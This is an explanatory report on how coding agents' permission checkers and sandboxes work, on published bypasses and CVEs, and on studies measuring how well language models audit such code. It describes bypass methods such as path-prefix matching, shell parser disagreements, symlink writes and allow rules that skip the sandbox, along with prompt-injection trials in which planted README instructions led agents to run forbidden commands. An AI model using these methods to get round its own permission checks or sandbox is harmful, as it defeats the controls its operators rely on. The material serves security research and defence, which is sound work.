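# Can language models reliably audit agent sandboxes and tool permissions?

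## Agent sandboxes, permission checks and what an audit should find

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to read and edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The model chooses its own actions, and hostile text that it reads can steer it, an attack called prompt injection. Developers therefore restrict the agent with permission rules and sandboxes. Permission rules list the tools, commands, files and addresses that the agent may use freely, must ask before using, or may not use. A sandbox, which the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, limits what a program can read, write or contact while it runs. Both controls are ordinary code and configuration with the usual bugs, and developers increasingly ask a language model to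 check them for security flaws. How far developers can rely on the answer depends first on what the controls do and what counts as a flaw.

### From a proposed action to a running program

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes the controls of all three products as they stood in May 2026. In each product, the model acts only by emitting a tool call, a request that names a tool and its arguments. The program around the model (the harness) decides how to handle the request.

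In Claude Code, that decision falls largely to the permission checker, the code that compares a proposed action with the permission rules and returns allow, ask or deny. The checker looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Users can also install hooks, which are their own scripts that run before the checker applies the rules. A hook can block a call, but Anthropic notes that a hook's "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. The default mode lets the agent read without asking and prompts the user for most other actions, while a mode for isolated machines removes the prompts altogether.

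Shell commands are harder to check because one line can contain several commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits the line at the shell's separators and requires every part to pass. It strips certain wrappers, such as a command that sets a time limit on another, and recognises a built-in set of read-only commands that need no approval. When it cannot parse a command, it asks the user.

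The sandbox, if there is one, comes next. Plaskett says it was introduced because people who face too many prompts approve them unread, and a sandbox lets routine actions go ahead without one. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off by default, and Anthropic states that it covers only shell commands, while the built-in tools that read and write files run outside it under the permission rules alone. Cursor's desktop version turns the sandbox on by default and lets the agent write and execute inside the project folder without prompts, but it prompts the user when the agent tries to reach beyond that folder or a list of trusted hosts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has a sandbox mode, which sets what commands can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. Its default settings keep the network off and allow writes only in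 the workspace, where the version-control data and Codex's own configuration folder stay read-only.

All three also provide a way to run commands outside the sandbox if they cannot work inside it. In Claude Code, the agent may retry a failed command unsandboxed. The user normally sees a prompt first, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A rule added only to avoid prompts can therefore let that command run unsandboxed. Anyone who reads the rules and the sandbox settings separately can easily miss this.

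### Reviewing the controls, not the actions

Language models already do a different job in these products, approving individual actions as the agent proposes them. Claude Code's "auto" mode uses a classifier for this, and Codex offers a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the Codex reviewer. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judges the other 720 and denies 7. On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions it should have denied. The paper cautions against treating it as a guarantee of security.

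None of those figures measures how well a model audits. A run-time reviewer is given one action, the user's request and a policy, and decides whether to allow that action. In an audit, a model reads the source code of the permission checker, the sandbox profile and the configured rules, and reports flaws that would affect every action of a certain form. The two also fail differently. The Codex reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval, so it never sees an action that a faulty checker has wrongly allowed.

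A developer also cannot audit an agent by asking it what it is allowed to do. Plaskett found that models sometimes name nonexistent tools when asked which tools they have, and he recommends checking the harness's implementation instead.

Even when the source code is open, an auditor needs to know which bad outcomes count as vulnerabilities. Plaskett reports that before his research he found it hard to tell attacks that work "by design" from those that cross a boundary the vendor undertakes to defend. For example, a developer might download a project whose settings run a malicious script. Vendors regard this as a vulnerability if the script runs before the dialog that asks whether to trust the folder appears, but as the user's own risk if it runs after the developer accepts. Once a user has trusted a folder, the flaws that vendors have agreed to fix are mostly sandbox escapes, actions that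 skip a permission prompt, and overwriting of sensitive files such as the agent's own configuration. Smaller groups involve network rules and links that open the agent from a browser.

When the hacking contest Pwn2Own added coding agents in Berlin in 2026, it had to decide which exploits to count. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the rules required an exploit to work through a common use of the agent, and excluded both manipulations of the model that cross no security boundary and exploits that need an unsafe mode. An audit can use the same test, but auditors often have to judge borderline cases that a contest can decline.

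### The folder /work and its neighbour

A textbook example shows how much of this an auditor has to know. An operator wants an agent to write only in the folder /work. The permission checker takes the path of the file that the agent wants to write and tests whether the text begins with "/work":

| Requested path | Begins with "/work"? | Inside the folder /work? |
|---|---|---|
| /work/notes.txt | yes | yes |
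| /home/notes.txt | no | no |
| /work-private/notes.txt | yes | no |
| /work/../home/notes.txt | yes | no (".." means one folder up) |

The third line makes a classic mistake. It compares characters instead of folders, so it also accepts a neighbouring folder whose longer name begins with the allowed folder's name. Most programmers would call this a bug, and they would usually be right, but a reviewer needs several facts from outside that line to establish that it is a security flaw.

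Whether prefix matching is a vulnerability depends partly on the rule the operator intended. If a machine has folders /work-a and /work-b and the operator meant to open all of them, a check that matches their shared prefix works correctly. Some permission systems offer prefix matching on purpose. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(ls *)`, with a space before the asterisk, permits the command `ls`, which lists files. Without the space, the rule also permits `lsof`, an unrelated program. Anthropic documents this difference as part of the rule syntax.

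Another is what happens to the path before it reaches the test. Some other module may normalise paths, that is, rewrite them in a standard form. If that module only resolves ".." and symbolic links (files that point to another location), it fixes the fourth line in the table but not the third, since /work-private is already in standard form. If it rewrites the path relative to /work, the third line's path becomes "../work-private/notes.txt", which no longer begins with "/work". The obvious repair, testing for "/work/" with a final slash, rejects the third line but still admits the fourth unless something resolves the dots first. A reviewer who sees only the checker cannot tell which of these situations holds.

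The severity of the checker's mistake also depends on whether the sandbox applies, which in Claude Code varies by tool. A shell command that copies a file into /work-private would fail in an active sandbox that permits writes only to the working directory and a temporary one. The same write through the built-in Write tool would bypass the sandbox, so the checker is the only barrier and its mistake is serious. In a product where the operating system restricted every write, the faulty test would still be worth fixing, but an attacker would gain little from it.

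Real tools have had similar flaws. Claude Code versions before 0.2.111 used prefix matching where they should have compared canonical paths, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. To exploit this, an attacker needs to get untrusted text in front of the model, and a folder whose name starts with the same characters as the working folder must exist or the attacker must be able to create one. GitHub rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10. A month earlier, the same kind of error had come to light in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, records that the server could grant access to unintended files when the start of their path matched an allowed directory. Plaskett observed more generally that a vulnerability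 in one agent often turned up in another because the designs are alike. Published cases should therefore help a model find familiar flaws, but this is little evidence that it would find flaws without a published precedent.

### Recall, precision and repeatability

Scoring a review requires a ground truth, which is a list of the flaws known to be in the code. Suppose the list for a permission checker has 10 flaws. A model reviews the code and files 8 reports, of which 4 each describe a different flaw on the list and 4 are wrong.

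Recall is the share of the known flaws that the review reports, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reports that describe real flaws, here 4 of 8, or 50%. A reviewer can score high on one and low on the other. If it files only one report and that report is correct, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%. A reviewer that flags every function in the program may reach full recall with a precision close to zero.

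Repeatability is the extent to which a second review of the same code, by the same model with the same instructions, gives the same findings. Language models' findings usually vary from run to run. Suppose two runs each find 4 of the 10 flaws in a piece of code and each make 4 wrong reports. Both have a recall of 40%, but they may have only 2 flaws in common out of the 6 they found between them. Pooling the runs would then raise recall to 60%. If the wrong reports were all different, though, a developer would have 14 reports to check, of which 6 were correct, and precision would fall from 50% to about 43%.

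People compile the list of flaws used as ground truth, and they may miss some. If one of the 4 "wrong" reports turns out to describe a real flaw that everybody had overlooked, the list grows to 11, recall becomes 5 of 11 and precision 5 of 8. The compilers also have to decide whether the /work test belongs on the list in a product whose sandbox would block the write, and their decision determines whether a review that reports it is counted as right or wrong. A published recall figure for permission code therefore means little without the rule used to decide what was a flaw.

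### What "reliable" means for three uses

Recall of 40% and precision of 50% may be good or useless, depending on what the developer wants from the review.

Language models are good auditors for someone who only wants to find some bugs. The developer checks 8 reports and fixes 4 flaws. The 6 flaws the model missed are no more harmful than before, provided nobody assumes the rest of the code is clean. The audit is useful if the average report is worth the time it takes to check, which depends mainly on precision. Poor repeatability may even help, because a second run can then find flaws that the first missed.

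To rank what to fix, a reviewer must also judge how severe each flaw is. In the /work case, the same line of code is urgent or minor depending on which writes the sandbox covers. Recall matters mainly for the worst flaws, because a list that omits the most dangerous one misdirects effort even if the rest is well ordered. Repeatability also matters, because a team can hardly plan from a list if its top flaw disappears when the review is repeated the next day.

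Certifying that a design is safe means claiming that it has no serious flaws, which requires high recall and known coverage. With 40% recall, a review misses 6 of the 10 flaws, and an attacker may need only one. How much a clean report should lower anyone's estimate of the remaining flaws depends on the review's recall, and the estimate applies only to the code it covered. Coverage is hard to establish because controls vary with settings, operating system and interface. Plaskett reports that Claude Code's command-line version has six permission modes and three sandbox settings, which makes 18 combinations before accounting for the operating system. The sandbox is not available on native Windows. Plaskett also found that controls can differ widely between the graphical and command-line versions of the same product. A review that read the checker but skipped the Windows path handling, or never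 considered the unsandboxed retry, may report no flaws and be correct about everything it read, yet give false assurance about the whole product.

### Why permission code resists review

Many familiar security bugs can be traced to a specific piece of code, such as a dangerous function or an unchecked length. In permission code, the flaw is often a check that is missing or comes too late. On Windows, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.90 ran a routine system lookup at start-up and only then applied a setting that stops Windows from picking up programs in the current folder. A downloaded project could therefore run its own code before the user had agreed to trust it. Neither the lookup nor the setting was wrong on its own, but they ran in the wrong order. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have to ask what else could happen before the trust dialog, and nothing in any particular line would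 lead them to ask that.

Other flaws arise between components. The checker parses a command to predict what it will do, but the shell then parses the same text by its own rules, and the two can disagree. Plaskett calls these disagreements parser differentials and cites a recent case in Codex where the checker misread a special PowerShell marker, so that a seemingly harmless command could write a file. To catch this, a reviewer has to know the checker's source and also the shell's grammar, which is not in the repository. The list of read-only commands is hard to review for a similar reason, since its correctness depends on every option of every program on it. Commands that are harmless separately can also be unsafe together. Changing folder is harmless, and so is asking git, the version-control program, for its status. Yet Claude Code prompts when a command moves to a different folder and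 then runs git there, because git can execute scripts that it finds in the new folder.

Above all, whether a finding is correct depends on intent, which the code usually doesn't state. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command stops the form that the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A model might well report, accurately, that a deny rule on `git push` misses a push written in a less common form. By Anthropic's definition this isn't a flaw, so the report would count as a false positive in a scored test, even though the operator who wrote the rule may have believed that it blocked every push.

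Vendors have the least control over the rules. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and concluded that every enforcement mechanism he reviewed relies on an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. Yet other work in the same survey finds that real lists of forbidden commands break easily. Trębacz and colleagues found such a mistake inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command that begins with the word "python" to run outside the sandbox. This rule removes most of the sandbox's protection, since a Python script can do almost anything its user can do. An audit of the checker's code alone would find nothing wrong, because the checker applies the rule exactly as the user wrote it.

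## Flaws found in deployed permission checkers

Scoring an audit of a permission checker requires first finding the checker's flaws by some means other than reading it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) did this for eight coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Qwen Code, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. It used differential testing, which gives two programs the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible flaw. It compared each vendor's unmodified checker with Bash, the usual command shell on Linux.

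Li wrote a read-only policy that permits about two dozen programs and subcommands for inspecting files and forbids all other programs and any file change. Each checker received this policy in its own rule syntax and judged one command at a time. Separately, Bash ran each command in an isolated container without a network, while monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. A command counted as a violation if the checker allowed it and its observed effects broke the policy. Commands with no forbidden effect were excluded, so text that only looked dangerous could not affect a score.

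Li catalogued 17 root causes across the eight products, counting variants that follow the same code path as one. Fifteen are enforcement defects, in which the product fails to enforce the rules on the agent. The other two are permissive defaults that let commands through by design in modes for running without a user.

### Where approval and execution part ways

Seven of the 17 root causes are parsing disagreements between the checker and the shell. One of the seven comes from an open-source parsing library that both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. For certain inputs, the library treats a second command as part of the first command's arguments. Mistral Vibe's list of forbidden commands, its 15 special checks for particular programs and its path check all work from the library's output, so none of them processes the second command.

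Claude Code, which was not in Li's sample, has had the same problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (February 2026) reports that it misparsed a piece of syntax from Zsh, another shell, and could therefore write files outside the working folder without prompting the user. Tests that use only Bash, as Li's did, would not reveal that flaw.

Even when the checker and the shell agree about what a command is, the permitted program may do more than the checker assumes. Many programs for viewing or sorting text can also write a file or start another program if the command asks for it. A checker that recognises the program's name and ignores the rest will let this through. Li drew 55 such cases from the programs' manuals, using only programs that the policy permits:

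| Product | Allowed, of 55 commands with forbidden side effects | Sent to the user, of 161 harmless commands |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 44 | not comparable |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |

Li picked each of the 55 commands for its forbidden effect, so these rates don't apply to everyday commands. Still, every checker had this gap, and interrupting the user more often did not reliably close it. Codex asked about harmless commands more than any other product and still allowed 39 of the 55. Better parsing would not have solved the problem either. An early version of Li's own replacement checker, which had no descriptions of what individual programs can do, allowed 32 of the 55.

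Continue partly failed the tests that produced its 9, a few months after it had fully passed a different set. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI, a security firm, bypassed the command filters of every agent it surveyed except Continue, which blocked every bypass that the firm tried.

A sandbox should catch what the checker misses, and Codex's sandbox does so when it is on. Li ran the 55 commands in Codex's read-only sandbox with no allow rules, and none left a changed file behind. The same was true of 33 commands from earlier public advisories and 28 that tamper with project files. But when a command matches an allow rule, Codex runs it without the sandbox. With allow rules for the inspection programs, the same read-only setting left 39 of the 55 commands unconfined, along with 7 of the 33 and 15 of the 28. Li partly inferred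 these figures from the checker's verdicts, and confirmed in ten live runs that no sandbox process started.

Whether this is a bug is debatable. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for the feature, defines "allow" as running the command "outside the sandbox without prompting". OpenAI (2026) writes that its own engineers' agents run common harmless commands this way. Codex therefore behaves as documented, but Li calls the result a defect because the user has also asked for a read-only sandbox. A user who relies on the sandbox to make up for a weak rule loses that protection whenever a command matches the rule.

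### From a wrong verdict to a changed file

A wrong verdict does harm only if an agent issues the command. Li had two models, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4.1-flash, drive the unmodified products. In the trials with restrictive rules, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 runs with OpenAI's model and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek's. In six of the nine DeepSeek runs without the forbidden effect, the model made no shell call. Only Qwen Code's checker stopped a test command as written, once with each model. All 56 control trials came out as expected, so the checkers were on and working in the ordinary sense.

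Because the prompts told the models directly to run the test commands, the trials show that an agent can reach these flaws, but not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller set of runs, Li planted the instructions in a project's README file instead. With gpt-5.6-luna, the attack worked in all four runs on OpenCode and all five on Roo Code. With the other model, it worked in two of four runs on OpenCode and one of five on Roo Code.

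The *ParseGap* results also warrant caution because the paper is a November 2026 preprint whose author is proposing a replacement for the checkers it criticises. It covers only Linux, leaves out closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and does not count commands that read private files. Li reported the new defects to the vendors on 22 November 2026 with a 90-day disclosure window. Li has withheld the inputs that trigger unpatched defects, so outsiders cannot repeat some of the most important cases until the window closes.

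*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary coding tasks in projects that also contained malicious material, and ran 2,500 trials on six products with a single model. It also found that a forbidden operation could still be reachable through permitted tools. But lists of allowed and forbidden commands reduced the effects of attacks while interfering little with the work, and switching on automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. A flawed checker is therefore still far better than none, so it is worth some effort to find its flaws.

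### What 171 advisories leave out

Li also counted 171 public advisories that vendors and researchers issued between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people typically control through messaging apps.

OpenClaw's share of the reported flaws may reflect close scrutiny more than poor quality. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, of which 77 concerned the command-approval engine and 39 the container that serves as a sandbox. The project had gained over 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 reports, and another 150 followed in under two weeks, while developers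 were still merging the earlier fixes. A product with fewer advisories is therefore not necessarily safer.

Some flaws never get an advisory because the vendor does not accept that they are flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes one, found by the security firm Wiz, in which the approval prompt can show a harmless file name while the write follows a link to a sensitive file elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had released no fix when Wiz published. Anthropic replied that the case was "outside our threat model" because a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision. Later versions of Claude Code nevertheless resolve the link, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. That article gives vulnerability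 numbers only for Amazon's and Cursor's products, so a count based on those numbers would miss four of the six affected assistants.

Vendors also fix flaws without announcing them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a researcher's complaint that Anthropic did this with a hole in Claude Code's network sandbox. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic says it found and fixed the problem before receiving the researcher's report and recorded the change in a public repository. However, it reportedly assigned no vulnerability number and left the fix out of the release notes.

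Security advisories can come late. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, reviewed five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026, all for tools that check something other than what finally runs. Mistral Vibe's fix had been available since 12 September. Roo Code's users will never get a fix because the project has shut down. Rashidi notes that several attempts against Claude Code and Codex at the Pwn2Own contest used vulnerabilities that the vendor already knew about. Some of those presumably had no public entry at the time.

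Outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed-source product has a given security control. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 products. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83. They could not determine whether it was present in the other 112, and these unresolved cases were more common among the closed-source products.

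Counting advisories can also overstate the number of distinct flaws. In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed three bypasses of the approval engine in three days, treating them as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to one assumption, that software can tell what a command will do by examining its text. Evaluators who use these advisories as ground truth have to decide whether a model that identifies the assumption, but none of the individual bypasses, has found three flaws, one or none, and that decision affects the model's measured recall.

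### Correct parts, unsafe combinations

Many of these flaws come from how components interact. Each component works as specified, so a reviewer can read any one file carefully and find nothing wrong. In Codex, the checker matches the rule the user wrote, the sandbox blocks writes whenever it runs, and the manual explains how an allow rule connects the two. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to follow the approval into the code that launches the command and then consider what the user expected from a read-only setting.

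GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that arose from the interaction of two components. Sandboxed commands could not write outside the project, but they could create links that pointed there. The main program, which runs outside the sandbox, wrote only to paths that appeared to be inside the project, but it followed those links. Together, the two could write outside the project, though neither could alone. A reviewer who checked only the sandbox could correctly report that its write restrictions held, and one who checked only the file-writing code could also miss the flaw.

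Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, found similar chains in the workflows that vendors run on their own code repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes one part of a workflow approving a command because it looks safe and another publishing the output because that is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says. Anthropic patched each chain that he reported, and from each patch he could see where the boundary had moved and where to look next. People often run model reviews only on the lines that a patch changes, and such a review might well confirm that the patch works but never reach the neighbouring gap.

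The side effects of permitted programs should be the easiest flaws for a model to find by reading, since the list of programs usually sits in one place and a model that knows the public manuals could check each program in turn. Parsing disagreements are harder to find, and sometimes the reviewer also needs the source of a third-party library. The precedence flaw that Li found in Qwen Code is between these two in difficulty. One function correctly returns "ask", but a later one can let a user's allow rule change the result to "allow". Both functions are in the product's own code, but a reviewer has to trace a decision from the first to the second to see the mistake.

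Of the 33 commands that Li took from earlier advisories, Continue's checker still allowed 2, while Cline's and Qwen Code's each allowed 21. A model that has seen the published cases has a fair chance of recognising similar flaws.

OpenClaw shows two further ways careful reading can fail. Its code passed container settings straight to Docker, which runs the containers, without checking whether they allowed an escape. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6, so the flaw was mostly missing code, and a reviewer had almost no faulty lines to find. Separate code that decides who may send the agent instructions on Telegram accepted usernames, which someone else can claim after a user gives them up. The project's tests required this behaviour, and the fix reversed the expected result. A model that treats passing tests as evidence of what the developers intended would have concluded, with some justification,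 that the code was right.

### What researchers study

Academic papers rarely test deployed permission policies. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, which sorts them into 17 categories, six propose access controls, five propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six test whether agents break out of their limits or do risky things. Only two measure whether the policies people deploy work. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) used a model to suggest alternative commands, then ran them to see which achieved a blocked operation. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub failed, depending on the type of bypass. The other paper draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

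None of the isolation or access-control papers retested its own defence against bypasses like these, and none compared an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. Rashidi also points to a family of timing flaws in which a program fails to check again before acting. It can act on a file that has changed since it was checked, or keep trusting a tool's description after approving it once. Researchers study these two flaws separately, and the papers on one do not cite the papers on the other. No access-control paper in the survey covers actions that an agent has permission to take but that nobody asked for.

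Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and eight of the categories contain only one paper, so the small counts may reflect papers the search missed. Even so, no category covers reviews of a permission checker's source code, whether by people or by models. The one category on static analysis concerns code that agents write. The closest later work is the survey of 40 products by Zhu and colleagues, in which researchers and language models independently rated whether each control exists, which is much easier to determine than whether it can be bypassed.

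## Controlled tests of models reviewing permission code

Very few researchers have given a language model the source code of an agent's permission checks and scored its reports against a list of known defects. The most direct attempt is Kwon's *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Kwon, an independent researcher, had written a detailed protocol for reviewing code and wanted to show that a good process matters more than a strong model. Later experiments in the paper did not support this, and Kwon withdrew several of the early results.

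### Five files and eight listed defects

The first experiment used five files of 162 to 219 lines from OpenCode and three other open-source agent projects, Hermes, OpenHuman and Goose. A quality-assurance engineer, who was not an expert programmer, read them before any model did and noted eight defects, which served as the ground truth:

| File | What it does | Defects on the list |
|---|---|---|
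| OpenCode | Lists commands for the permission rules | 138 hard-coded entries without structure or tests |
| Hermes, instructions | Tells an agent how to direct another agent | Text that breaks off; inconsistent formatting; placeholders that keep the examples from running |
| OpenHuman | Scores how fresh an agent's memories are | Checks that can never trigger; three separate guards for one limit |
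| Hermes, approvals | Passes on requests to approve dangerous commands | Broad error handling that hides failures |
| Goose | Asks a model which tool calls only read data | Deeply nested conditions |

Only three of the five files deal with permissions, and none of the eight defects would obviously let an agent do something its rules forbid. The broad error handling comes closest, but Kwon's example of that type of error is code that returns "deny" for any error. The caller cannot tell a refusal from a crash, but the action is still blocked. Recall on this list measures how often a model notices what a quality engineer noticed, so it should not be used as a measure of recall for security flaws.

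Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, reviewed each file in two ways. The structured review followed Kwon's protocol, in which the model examines design, security, the interface to other code and maintainability, then challenges its own findings and retracts weak ones. The other review used a one-sentence prompt requesting all design and security defects, each with a line number and one of three severity grades.

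The structured review fully matched two of the eight defects, and the one-sentence review fully matched none. Counting partial matches, the structured review found five and the one-sentence review four. Both reviews ran in one session, with the structured one first, so the model may still have had the earlier findings in its context during the second review. The grader also knew which prompt had produced each finding. One of the one-sentence review's partial matches was for the broad error handler, where it identified the right line but called the clause redundant instead of saying that it hid failures.

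Kwon later repeated the comparison with every review in its own session. Each prompt was run over the files three times, giving it 24 chances to match a listed defect. A grader from another model family scored the reviews without being told which prompt had produced them. The structured reviews had 6 full matches and the one-sentence reviews had 5. The one-sentence reviews now identified both of the defects that accounted for the original gap. Padding the one-sentence prompt to a comparable length left its score at 5. Replacing the full protocol with a two-sentence summary produced only 3 matches.

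No review in any pass found the three defects in the Hermes instructions. Of the other 15 defects, which were in the code, Sonnet 4.6 fully matched 6 by one score and 5 by the other, although each file was short enough to read in one go.

The engineer's list also leaves out defects that matter more for an audit. In the first run, the structured review reported that the Hermes approval file turns permission for one session into an "allow always" grant. Depending on how the receiving program treats that label, a user who meant to approve a command for one session might approve it permanently. A blind grader later called this report minor, but not false. Because the engineer had not noted the problem, finding it did not affect a review's score.

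Kwon sorted the structured review's 49 findings into four types: 14 failures hidden from the caller, 12 preconditions that the code states but doesn't enforce, 11 cases of valid code that applies the wrong rule, and 4 checks that can never trigger. These published counts add up to only 41. The wrong-rule cases most resemble the flaws that Li found in deployed checkers.

### Severity grades and a false alarm in Goose

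In the first run, the two reviews gave the highest severity grade to seven distinct findings. Six came from the one-sentence prompt and three from the protocol, with two in common. Kwon at first took this as a sign that the one-sentence prompt exaggerates. To check, Kwon pooled all the findings, removed the grades and prompt labels, and had separate instances of Claude grade them again from the source code. None of the seven kept the highest grade. Three dropped to the middle grade, three dropped to the lowest, and the grader rejected one as factually wrong. Gemini and GPT-5.5 graded the same pool and didn't give any finding the highest grade either.

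Part of this drop comes from a narrower definition of the top grade. The new rubric reserved it for defects that block normal operation or are directly exploitable, while the original reviews also gave it to defects that need hostile input. That distinction is questionable for permission code, whose main purpose is to withstand hostile input. Still, the top of the list changed completely with the grader, so such a review would have given a developer little help in deciding what to fix first.

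The regrading also gives a rough estimate of precision. The Claude graders rejected 8 of about 75 findings as factually wrong, Gemini rejected 7 of 69, and GPT-5.5 rejected 14 of 69. If the graders were right, about 80% to 90% of the findings were true statements about the code. Most of the findings were minor, and a true remark about code quality is not necessarily a security flaw.

The graders were not always right. The one-sentence review claimed that other code could change OpenCode's permission table, and the Claude grader gave this claim the middle grade. A human rater, who was not independent of the project, at first gave it the top grade, but withdrew that grade after opening the source file and seeing that the table is private to its module.

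The rejected finding came from the one-sentence review of the Goose file. Goose uses a language model to identify tool calls that only read data and puts those on a list for automatic approval. If Goose cannot parse the model's answer, the list stays empty and no calls are approved automatically. This makes Goose somewhat less convenient without weakening its protection. The review gave the failure the top severity grade, as though an empty list meant that nothing was restricted. An Opus model that Kwon had set to challenge the findings rejected this one, as did the blind Claude grader and Gemini. GPT-5.5 kept it as a minor issue.

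The structured review had reported a real but smaller problem in the same file. The function that returns the list cannot signal an error, so its caller cannot tell "no call is read-only" from "the answer was unreadable". The dangerous case, opposite to the false alarm, is a readable answer that wrongly lists a file-writing tool as read-only, because no fixed rule would catch the mistake. Both reviews reported this weakness, and the blind grader left it at the middle grade. To separate the false alarm from the two sound findings, a reviewer has to trace each failure to the point where Goose decides whether to approve a call.

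### A larger model and a longer prompt

Kwon preregistered the next experiment, fixing the design and the rules for interpreting the results before running anything. The experiment compared a small and a large Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each with the full protocol and with the one-sentence prompt. Kwon added eight files with publicly disclosed security defects to the five original files, which made 13 defective files with 16 listed defects. Kwon also included seven files in their repaired state. Every combination of model and prompt reviewed each defective file three times and each repaired file once, for 184 runs.

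| Difference in recall, in percentage points (95% interval) | Full matches only | Partial matches included |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 compared with Haiku 5.5 | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |
| Protocol compared with one sentence | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) |

The larger model made 16 more full matches than the smaller one in 96 chances. The protocol improved neither measure and may have done slight harm. Kwon had chosen the measure that includes partial matches as the primary one, and the rules written in advance did not cover a protocol that lowers recall, so the official result is "cannot decide". The protocol is also about 54 kilobytes long, so comparing it with one sentence cannot separate the effect of structure from that of length.

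The protocol again showed no advantage when the test was repeated with the previous generation of models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 led Haiku 4.5 by 13.5 points when partial matches were included. The paper's best-supported result is therefore that a stronger model finds more, although this rests on one family of models and one small set of files.

Kwon publishes only the differences, not the share of the 16 defects that each model found or what the models reported on the seven repaired files. Three defects had no match under any combination, so no combination can have found more than 13 of 16, or 81%. Opus 5.5 with the one-sentence prompt beat Haiku 5.5 with the protocol by 22.9 points in full matches, so its recall was at least 22.9%. A developer can't tell from this range whether Opus 5.5 is a weak reviewer or a fairly good one.

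Kwon does not name the three defects that every combination missed, and offers the scores for individual defects in the earlier tests only on request. The three may well be the ones in the Hermes instructions, which every earlier pass had also missed. If so, at least one review found, or partly found, each of the disclosed security defects.

The missing results for the repaired files matter more. A model that reports the same defect before and after the repair has recognised a kind of file that tends to have defects, rather than detected the defect itself. Without those results, nobody can tell how many of the matches were like this.

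### Scanners, and a model that changed or didn't

Kwon also ran Semgrep, a widely used static analysis tool, on the four code files with six sets of rules, and it reported no issues. Ruff, a Python checker, with all its rules switched on, flagged the broad error handler and some style issues, but it could not detect that the handler prevents callers from telling one failure from another.

This alone is weak evidence against security scanners, since most of the listed defects are not the kind they look for. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from web applications in *ABSENTIA*. They collected 30 published access-control flaws, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL, another static analysis tool, found any of them. Such tools can check whether a familiar guard is present, but the right guard depends on the application's own policy.

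Kwon also found that Sonnet 4.6 reported much less in the second of two rounds of reviews, although the files and the model name were the same, a problem that affects every figure in this field. Kwon says the yield fell to roughly a third, but the averages beside that claim show a smaller drop, from 1.8 findings per review to 0.8 with the protocol and from 2.6 to 1.6 with the padded one-sentence prompt. Those averages are also hard to reconcile with the earlier round's totals of 45 and 64 findings on five files.

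The size of the drop is unclear. Prompt length explains part of it, and Kwon could not check whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name over the three months. A recall figure measured in June may not apply to the model available under the same name in September.

### Known flaws in OpenClaw

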